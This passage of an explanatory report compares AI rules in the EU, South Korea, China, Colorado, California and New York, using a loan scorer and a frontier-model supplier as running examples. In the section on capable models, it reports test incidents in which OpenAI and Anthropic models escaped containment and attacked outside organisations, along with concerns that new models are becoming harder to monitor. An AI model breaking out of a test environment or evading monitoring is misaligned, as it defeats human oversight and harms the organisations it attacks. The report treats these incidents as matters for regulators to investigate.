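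The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act gave lower estimates of €6,000 to €7,000 to bring an average high-risk system worth about €170,000 into compliance, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It is not yet possible to tell from actual spending which estimate is closer, because the duties have not begun. Much of the cost is fixed. A firm that spends €40,000 on compliance for a scorer and sells it to ten banks spends €4,000 per customer, while a start-up with one customer must recover the full €40,000 from that customer.

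### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

Besides postponing the duties for credit scoring, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several other dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI for intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material; marking of output by generators already on sale before 2 August 2026 |
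| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The European Union's amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. Its notes record Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, must therefore be wrong in dating the amendment's adoption to 29 May.

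### What else the amendment changed

The new ban covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It applies to providers of purpose-built "nudifier" apps. It also applies to the provider of a general image service if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical changes and the service lacks reasonable safeguards. Suitable safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to produce such material.

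Other changes reduce compliance work. SMEs and small mid-caps may use a shorter form for their technical documentation. SMEs that have no partner or linked companies may now use simplified quality management, which was previously limited to the smallest firms. Providers and deployers must still support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The amendment also moved the permission to use sensitive data for bias testing from Article 10 to a new Article 4a, and extended it to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. The bank can therefore use such data, under the same strict conditions as the firm, to check whether the scorer treats ethnic groups differently.

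If a model developer sold its own loan scorer, the Commission's AI Office would now normally supervise it. National authorities still supervise the scoring firm, which rents its model from an unrelated company.

### The dispute over the delay

EAIF's *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025), an industry position paper, had called for delaying the high-risk requirements by 12 to 24 months. Legislators delayed them by 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for products, because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. A firm that had prepared its files for August 2026 might have had to redo them when the standards appeared.

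Caroli points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that standards are voluntary, so the Act could have applied without them. It could not work without national bodies to enforce it, so the member states' delay in setting up these bodies is a more serious problem than the lack of standards. This weakens the argument that firms needed relief because they could not comply. The scoring firm could have tested its scorer and written its documentation in 2026, but with less certainty that an authority would accept the result.

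The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment postponed the deadline without fixing the Act's design. The same standards are meant to serve fields as different as healthcare and policing, so a standard that works in one may be of little use in another. Notified bodies are scarce, and a firm that could not comply because a standard was missing may still lack it at the new deadline. Raposo adds that uncertainty favours companies with the money and lawyers to deal with it, but praises the new ban as a rare case of legislators fixing a specific problem.

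The shortage of notified bodies does not affect the loan scorer, because its provider can assess it without one, but the lack of standards does. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Even a complete set might not specify how many wrongful refusals are acceptable. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", but this undervalues the simpler paperwork, which matters to the small firms the article is concerned about.

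Others objected that people would wait longer for protection. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported regret among experts and members of the European Parliament when the Commission proposed the delay. The campaign group EDRi, quoted by CIO Dive, called the Commission's wider proposals a "sweeping deregulation agenda". The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) records the final vote as 423 in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions. In the meantime, loan applicants still have their rights under data protection and discrimination law.

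Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warned that sensitive systems could stay outside the Act permanently because its high-risk rules do not apply retroactively. The final text does allow this for some systems. If the firm sells its first scorer to a bank in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model for years without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, but those for private banks have no deadline.

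The exemption is most useful to a firm whose product stays the same, such as a fixed scorecard. A scoring system that runs on another company's language model will probably lose the exemption sooner, because developers often replace their models and switching to a new one may well count as a significant change. A firm could also delay an improvement to keep the exemption, even one that would reduce wrongful refusals.

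## What do South Korea, China and Colorado require?

The EU's main duties for credit scoring do not start until December 2027, but a provider that sells elsewhere faces other rules sooner. South Korea's AI Basic Act already covers AI that screens loans, although the government has mostly put off fines. China requires tests and a government filing before a company can offer a chatbot to the public. Colorado repealed a broad AI law before it came into force, and a narrower law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

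### Notices and labels in South Korea

The Korean Act puts duties on providers of high-impact AI and generative AI, and separate duties on providers of very large models. High-impact AI is AI that may seriously affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights in one of the areas the Act lists. Generative AI produces text, images or other output by imitating the structure of its input data.

Providers of either must tell users in advance that the product runs on AI. According to Shin & Kim, they can do so in a contract, a manual or on the screen. A generative AI provider must also label the output. For ordinary output, a mark that only software can read is enough, but a deepfake needs a label that people can clearly recognise. The Act waives some or all of these duties if the use of AI is obvious, or if the provider uses the AI only for internal business.

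Official guidance also distinguishes output that stays inside a service from output that leaves it, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government summary for exporters. The letter-drafting service could show a notice on the screen where the customer edits the letter, but the downloaded file would probably need its own mark.

For the loan scorer, the notice goes to the bank as the "user", and the applicant gets nothing from the scoring firm.

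The definition of generative AI may be too broad. Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (2026) describes 19 changes that the Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, requested in October. The federation fears that the definition could cover systems that only produce scores or probabilities. If so, the scoring firm would have to label every score as AI-generated, which the bank already knows.

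### Deciding whether a service is high-impact

A Korean provider must check whether its AI is high-impact before offering it. If it is unsure, it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT for a formal answer. Under the draft guidelines summarised in Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, an expert committee may advise the ministry, but the courts make the final decision.

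Loan screening is on the list, so the scoring firm's answer is fairly clear. Other financial services are harder to classify. At a Seoul seminar on 16 November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won asked whether high-impact AI includes systems that set insurance premiums or trade shares automatically (quoted in 김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Both can cost people a lot of money. Kang argued that firms should be able to tell in advance whether a service is high-impact, not that all such services should be.

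Even if a loan officer consults the score and then makes the final decision, Kang said, someone has to work out how much the score influenced the result. The EU's draft guidelines avoid that question for credit scoring by relying on the system's purpose.

### The five measures for high-impact AI

A provider of high-impact AI must take five measures and publish the main points of most of them. The table combines the Act's requirements with the details in the ministry's September 2025 drafts, as Baker Botts describe them. The examples show how the scoring firm might comply.

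| Measure | What the drafts expect | Example for the loan scorer | To be published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management plan | Written policies, named roles and a process that runs from design to retirement | A list of hazards, such as low scores for irregular income, with a review date | Main points |
| Explanation plan | The result, the main criteria behind it and an overview of the training data, as far as technically feasible | A guide for loan officers to what the scorer considers | Main points |
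| User protection | Lawful data, tests of unusual cases, live monitoring and remedies for harm | Tests on applicants with several jobs; a way for the bank to report errors | The measures |
| Human supervision | Rules on when people step in, a way to stop the system and trained staff | A manager who can switch the scorer off | Name and contact details |
| Records | Documents showing what the provider did, kept for five years | Dated versions of each plan and test report | Nothing |

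The provider posts this information on its website or at its premises and may leave out trade secrets. It must also make an effort to assess how the AI affects fundamental rights. Public bodies are supposed to favour products that have been assessed this way, which gives firms that sell to government a commercial reason to do the assessment.

These measures are mostly plans and procedures. The Act sets no maximum error rate, so a firm could complete all five and still sell a scorer that wrongly refuses 5 in 100 applicants. The words "technically feasible" also give firms some discretion over explanations, much as the wording of Japan's guidelines does.

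The ministry opened a notice with detailed rules on the five measures for comment in March 2026 and had not adopted it by 29 October, according to Busan Ilbo. The scoring firm therefore already has the duties but cannot be sure what will satisfy them. It can start with the five measures named in the Act and correct the details later.

The federation also wants to replace publication with a duty on developers to give the information to companies that build services on their AI. Developers currently only have to make an effort to supply it. The federation argues that much of the material is core technical information, so little of it can be published online. This duty would help the scoring firm, which needs facts about its rented model. But it is no reason to stop publishing, because the applicant would then lose one of the few sources of information about the scorer.

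### When fines begin

The maximum fine of 30 million won applies to only a few breaches. Cooley lists failing to notify users, failing to appoint a required domestic representative, and disobeying a corrective order or refusing an inspection. A firm that omits a label or neglects its risk plan first receives a corrective order, and can be fined if it ignores the order. The ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety.

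A foreign provider without a Korean office needs a domestic representative if it passes any of three thresholds: total revenue of 1 trillion won in the previous year, AI revenue of 10 billion won (about 6.6 million US dollars), or an average of a million Korean users a day. A scoring firm with a few large customers would reach the AI revenue threshold long before the user threshold.

The ministry's grace period lasts at least a year, so routine fines could start on 22 January 2027 at the earliest. It does not apply to cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. In late October, Busan Ilbo still reported only the one-year minimum, with no end date. The unfinished notices are a reason to wait longer, since it would be hard to punish a firm for failing to follow details that the ministry had not settled.

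The amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 mostly promote AI. According to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026), public bodies must now consider AI products first when buying, and the state supports people who have difficulty using AI. Companies still complained that the criteria for high-impact AI were unclear. Another amendment, reported in Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (2026), requires organisations that build training data in government projects to share it through a public hub.

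Members of parliament want larger changes. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would make providers set limits on an AI agent's permissions in advance. Another would make developers add machine-readable labels and service businesses add visible ones. A third would extend the high-impact class to AI that assigns work to employees. These were proposals, some to tighten the Act and others to loosen it.

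### A lender that builds its own AI

A lender might avoid the Korean Act's requirements by building its own AI to score applicants. The Act covers businesses that "provide" AI or products and services that use it. Kang pointed out that a bank that built its own scorer could say it provides loans and uses the AI only internally. On that reading, the bank is neither of the Act's two kinds of AI business and need not tell applicants that AI is assessing them. Applicants who do not know this can hardly challenge the result.

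If the bank buys its scorer, at least the scoring firm has to plan for risks and name a supervisor. If the bank builds the same scorer and the argument succeeds, nobody has those duties, although the same 50,000 people apply for loans each year. Even if the argument fails, the bank could try to avoid giving notice by claiming the exemption for internal business use.

Kang said that the law's wording lets such lenders argue they are exempt, but did not say that they are. Some in-house uses clearly deserve lighter treatment. In *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, a lawyer's column, 이 (2026) explains that a company does not become an AI business just because its staff summarise internal documents with a chatbot. But "internal" describes both the summary and the loan decision, even though only the loan decision affects someone outside the company.

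The business federation wants the law to treat in-house AI separately only when it is not high-impact, so its request is compatible with Kang's criticism. A revised Act could exempt the document summaries and expressly include the loan screener. The EU's AI Act already classifies such a lender as a provider.

The government has answered in general terms. On 6 November, the national AI strategy committee adopted the principle of amending the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Its vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, promised legislation that companies could predict and citizens could feel safe with (Electronic Times, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"*). On the day of Kang's speech, according to a ZDNet Korea headline, the government promised to improve the Act to support business innovation. These statements suggest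 that any remedy will come through an amendment. Until then, a cautious lender would follow the rules for high-impact AI anyway, because it cannot know which reading a court will accept.

### China's check before launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China, but not to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. They would cover the letter-drafting service but probably not a scorer sold only to banks.

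China's measures hold the provider responsible for what its service generates. The provider must use lawfully obtained training data, handle complaints, and stop and remove any illegal content it finds. It must then correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Forbidden content includes discrimination, false information, and anything that threatens state power or national unity. Providers must also uphold "core socialist values", so China's idea of a safe service is partly political.

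A service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this covers chatbots for the public. The provider tests its model and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, which reviews them before the national office decides. The provider may launch the service only after that decision.

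Companies have an easier route if they build on a model that someone else has already filed. They register the application with the local office and display the model's name and filing number. By the end of 2024, the regulator had accepted 302 filings, and local offices had registered 105 applications. The letter service could take this route with a filed Chinese model, but not with an unfiled foreign one.

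### The numbers in China's standard

The security assessment has fixed pass marks, which first appeared in February 2024 in the technical document TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, adopted the approach on 1 November 2025 with the same main figures.

| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
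| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, from a bank of at least 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse, from a bank of at least 500 | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer, from a bank of at least 500 | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

"Acceptable" means free of 31 listed risks, which fall into five groups: content that violates core socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of sensitive uses such as medical information. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. Training data can pass if people find up to 160 bad items among 4,000.

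The two refusal tests each use a sample of 300 questions. The model must refuse at least 285 questions in the first test and no more than 15 in the second. The second test consists of questions the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, along with gender and health, so a provider cannot pass both tests by blocking every sensitive topic.

The letters "GB/T" mark a recommended standard, which a company may normally ignore. But officials use these tests when they review filings, so a provider that wants to launch has little choice but to follow the standard. The tests also check little of a service's ordinary quality, so the letter service could pass them all and still put the wrong date in a customer's complaint to a landlord.

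Separate labelling rules have applied since 1 September 2025. A service that writes text must add a visible notice that the text is AI-generated and identify the provider in the file's metadata. A customer can ask for a copy without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

China penalises providers mainly under its laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, fines for serious breaches can reach 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover. Where no other law provides a penalty, the regulator can issue a warning, order a correction and suspend the service. For a new provider, being unable to launch is a more immediate risk than these penalties.

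The personal information law also protects the loan applicant, whom the generative AI rules mostly leave out. People can ask for an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects them, and can reject the decision if it was made solely by automated means.

### Colorado's repealed law and its replacement

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in the United States. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers would also have needed a risk management programme and regular impact assessments. Businesses called the law too complex, and legislators postponed it from February to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop it.

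Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's AI Act on 14 May 2026, before the original took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the new law drops the risk management and impact assessment duties and instead requires that people be told when a machine has influenced a decision about them. Until the new law takes effect in January, a lender in Colorado has no duties under either AI law, though it must still obey state and federal law on discrimination and credit.

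The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated technology that "materially influences" a decision in one of seven areas: education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the result, for example by scoring or ranking people. The law covers the loan scorer. The letter service can fall outside the law if its provider does not market it for such decisions and its terms of use forbid that use.

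Colorado calls the scoring firm a "developer", because the term includes anyone who sells a covered system. The firm must give the bank:

- a statement of the scorer's intended uses and known harmful uses;
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the firm knows them;
- its known limitations and risks;
- instructions for using it, monitoring it and reviewing its results;
- the information the bank needs for its notices to applicants.

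It must also tell the bank within a reasonable time about updates likely to affect the scorer's performance. Both companies keep their compliance records for at least three years.

The word "known" is a weakness because a firm must disclose a gap in wrongful refusals between ethnic groups only if it has found one, and the new law no longer requires it to look. Discrimination law provides some pressure, since an applicant can still sue under it, though the applicant would first have to suspect that the gap exists. In such a case, the court will divide the blame between the firm and the bank according to fault.

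### What a refused applicant can ask for

The bank must tell applicants beforehand that it uses the scorer, which it can do with a prominent public notice. If the bank refuses a loan, or offers much worse terms than similar people receive, it must describe the decision and the scorer's part in it in plain language within 30 days. It must also explain how the applicant can find out the scorer's name, version and developer and the kinds of personal data it used. The bank can combine this with the notice that federal credit law already requires, if the combined notice covers everything required.

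An applicant can then have wrong data corrected and ask a person to reconsider the decision. If a clerk typed a salary of $5,800 as $580, the applicant can have the figure corrected but has no right to have the score corrected, because the law excludes opinions, predictions and scores from this right.

The law defines human review more strictly than many banks might expect. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not simply default to the system's output, so an officer who glances at the score and confirms it doesn't meet the definition. But the bank has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and it could argue that spending an hour on a $300 overdraft is commercially unreasonable.

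Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. If each missing notice counted as a separate violation, 100 of them could cost the bank $2 million. Until 2030, a company normally gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly, or the violation cannot be fixed. Legislators expected modest enforcement, giving the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first financial year on the assumption that it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post.

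### What is still unsettled in Colorado

Colorado's attorney general has to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. The office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page lists a first draft on 11 August and a public hearing on 26 October. According to Byte Back (2026), a law blog, that draft set out when AI "materially influences" a decision and extended duties to companies in the middle of the supply chain.

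In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for more time, at least 12 months after the final rules. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw objected that this promise was not binding. That is true, but companies have been able to read the main duties since May, and most would have 60 days to correct a mistake. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, asked for stronger rules.

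The xAI lawsuit may matter more. Davis Wright Tremaine quote a court order that stops the attorney general from enforcing the old law or its replacement. The order covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Read literally, it would permanently protect a bank from enforcement over notices it failed to send during that time. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on 8 October that enforcement was still suspended. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) said on 20 November that the starting date had not changed.

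### The three systems compared

| | South Korea | China | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High-impact use in a listed area, or generative AI | Generative AI offered to the public | Output that materially influences a decision in one of seven areas |
| Evidence | Five measures, partly published; records kept for five years | Test results that reach fixed pass marks | Documents for the deployer; notices to consumers; records kept for three years |
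| Who checks | The provider; the ministry on request or in an investigation | The provider, then the regulator before launch | The attorney general, after a suspected violation |
| Sanction | Corrective order; fine of up to 30 million won | No launch; suspension; fines under other laws | Up to $20,000 per violation, usually after 60 days to correct it |
| Position in early December 2026 | In force; most fines deferred | In force | Starts on 1 January 2027; court order limits enforcement |

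Suppose the scorer wrongly refuses part-time workers five times as often as other applicants. In South Korea, the scoring firm's risk plan should lead it to look for the problem, but the applicants may never hear of it. In Colorado, each refused applicant learns that a scorer was involved and can ask for a person to review the decision, but one applicant cannot see a pattern that appears only across thousands of decisions. China's numerical tests would not reveal the pattern even if they applied to the scorer, because they examine the text a model writes, not a bank's refusals.

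The Korean and Colorado rules would therefore work better together. A firm that sells in both places could use its Korean risk plan to find the gap, and would then have to disclose that gap to its Colorado customers as a known limitation.

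## What further duties fall on developers of the most capable models?

The EU's high-risk duties, South Korea's list of high-impact uses and Colorado's new law all depend on what a service is for. Developers of the most capable models have further duties that apply whatever their customers build. They must look for ways a model could cause very large harm, explain how they will limit the danger, and report to a regulator or the public. These duties may apply to the company that rents a language model to the loan-scoring firm, though not to the firm itself.

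### Why some rules follow the model

The model behind a loan-scoring system might also be able to help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. A rule on credit scoring would not address that risk, and neither the scoring firm nor the bank is likely to test for it. The developer can test for it before releasing the model. The AI Act therefore regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, as the European Parliamentary Research Service explains.

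A model can also do harm before it is part of any service. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two cases from the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

Under the AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and have a copyright policy. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", large-scale risk specific to the most advanced capabilities. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

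### What a compute threshold measures

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), where an operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. A common estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of word fragments in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion fragments would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but far below the 10^26 that California, New York and South Korea use. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach 10^25 operations and 290 days to reach 10^26.

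A developer can calculate the number of training operations before training starts, but can only discover a model's abilities by testing it. The number doesn't measure those abilities. A better training method can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and a small model can learn from a larger one's answers. A finished model may also do more when it gets new tools or spends longer on each question.

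The threshold also becomes less selective as more models pass it. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for these models assumed that the rules would apply to 5 to 15 companies. Their statement, published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the rules, cites estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures of capability, and give developers a quick way to contest the presumption.

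The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines advanced AI by its capabilities, with no compute threshold, which avoids the problem. That is fine for a report, but if a law used such a definition, a developer could not tell whether the law would apply to a model it had not yet trained. Compute works better as a first filter, with a regulator able to correct the results. The AI Act allows this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

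### The Code of Practice, step by step

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from such developers. A developer that signs the code must first write a framework describing how it will assess and reduce systemic risks, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

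Suppose the scoring firm's supplier is about to release a new model.

1. **Identify the risks.** The supplier must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others and write scenarios for each, such as a criminal with little training shutting down a hospital.
2. **Analyse them.** The supplier tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm. For cyberattacks, it might count how many of 50 simulated company networks the model can break into. The estimate can be a number or just a word such as "moderate".
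3. **Apply limits set in advance.** The framework must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The supplier might set the first tier at 5 networks and the second at 25. It must also allow a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities, so it might treat 20 as the second tier. A model that breaks into 18 networks would pass, but only just.
4. **Apply safeguards.** These could include filtering the model's answers, training it to refuse some requests, or giving access only to vetted users at first. The supplier must also protect the model from theft, unless a more capable one is already free to download.
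5. **Decide and report.** The supplier may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. By the day of release, it normally sends the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the decision and describes what would undermine it. In this case, one such condition might be a new tool that lets the model break into 26 networks.

The supplier must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, unless an exception applies. It must report serious incidents by set deadlines. After release, it must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, unless the circumstances are exceptional.

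The Code also separates some jobs within the company. For example, a large developer can meet the rules on responsibility partly by having a senior executive who monitors risk and does not also run research or products. The scoring firm might know this separation from its internal audits.

### Who signed, and what the AI Office has done

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the large Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. Companies that did not sign still have to obey the Act if they sell their models in the EU.

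The AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists cybersecurity, safety and copyright among the topics.

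The Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient. The Office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what each company had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that in November the Office also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

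By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to the Bloomberg report that Stanciuc cites. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the replies.

Any case would have to overcome the Act's exemption for research, because both incidents happened during tests. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development before release, so a company that signed it will find it awkward to argue that testing does not count. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the law. The Commission's stronger argument may be that the companies should have assessed these risks for models they were already selling.

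### California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The term covers the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several ways, including cyberattacks and help with weapons. New York's RAISE Act, in the version agreed by the governor and legislators, takes a similar approach but requires more detail. Legislators dropped a ban in an earlier version on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

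Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires the company to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI system's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry.

| | EU | California | New York | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 operations | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Other conditions | Commission can add models below the threshold | Full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Annual revenue above $500 million | Decree also considers how advanced and how risky the system is |
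| Main evidence | Framework and Model Report for the AI Office, under the Code | Published framework and a report on each new model | Published framework and a report on each new model | Results for the ministry |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 30 million won, after ignoring a corrective order |
| Start | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2026; most fines deferred |

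All four leave much of the content to the company. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. This makes a published promise, such as one to test every model for cyberattack skills, enforceable, but it also gives companies an incentive to promise less.

### How a company's framework works

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, offers a template based mainly on the EU Code, with example wording and blanks to fill in. These documents generally specify dangerous abilities, the level at which each becomes serious, and the safeguards the company will then need.

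Anthropic's framework, for example, has a lower threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher threshold for help with new ones. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one.

Developers can't directly test whether a model could help someone build a new weapon, so they use substitutes, such as exam questions or trials in which people attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

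### Whether companies set and mark their own exam

Anthropic wrote the thresholds, tested the model and decided that it had passed. It also earns money from releasing the model. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and other signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

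Two resignations in 2026 added to these doubts. One was that of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10 per cent but judged current models low-risk.

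By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, October 2026). Robinson's resignation does not show that any report was false. But the reports are much of the evidence outsiders have, and neither his resignation nor OpenAI's reply lets them check whether a report is accurate.

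Defenders of the present rules reply that regulators do not yet know enough to decide what tests models should have to pass. The Code describes finding the best safety methods as "an evolving challenge". If legislators had written "no more than 25 of 50 networks" into the AI Act in 2024, developers might now be passing an obsolete test. China's regulators do set passing scores for chatbots, but those tests look for forbidden content, which a person can recognize by reading an answer. Testing whether a model could help design a new weapon is much harder.

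This is a good reason to let companies propose the thresholds, at least for now, but not to let them grade their own results. An outsider who doesn't know whether the limit should be 10 networks or 25 can still repeat the test and find that the model broke into 31 networks when the company reported 18.

Many experts favour outside checks. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 safety measures. Depending on the risk, 62 to 87 per cent agreed that third-party audits before release would be effective. The survey collected opinions before most of the rules applied and did not measure what audits achieve.

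The Code calls for outside evaluators before release, but a developer can skip them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer also chooses the evaluator, much as the scoring firm chooses its ISO auditor. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on what should count as qualified and independent.

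The Office could do more checking itself, but its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's drafters had called for 100 in the Office's AI safety unit. Other governments have similar gaps. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification.

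The argument from ignorance should also weaken over time, because the AI Office now receives unredacted frameworks and reports from several competing developers. If one company's limit is 10 networks and another's is 25, the Office can ask the second to explain the difference.

### The proposals in Congress

The United States has no federal law of this kind. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

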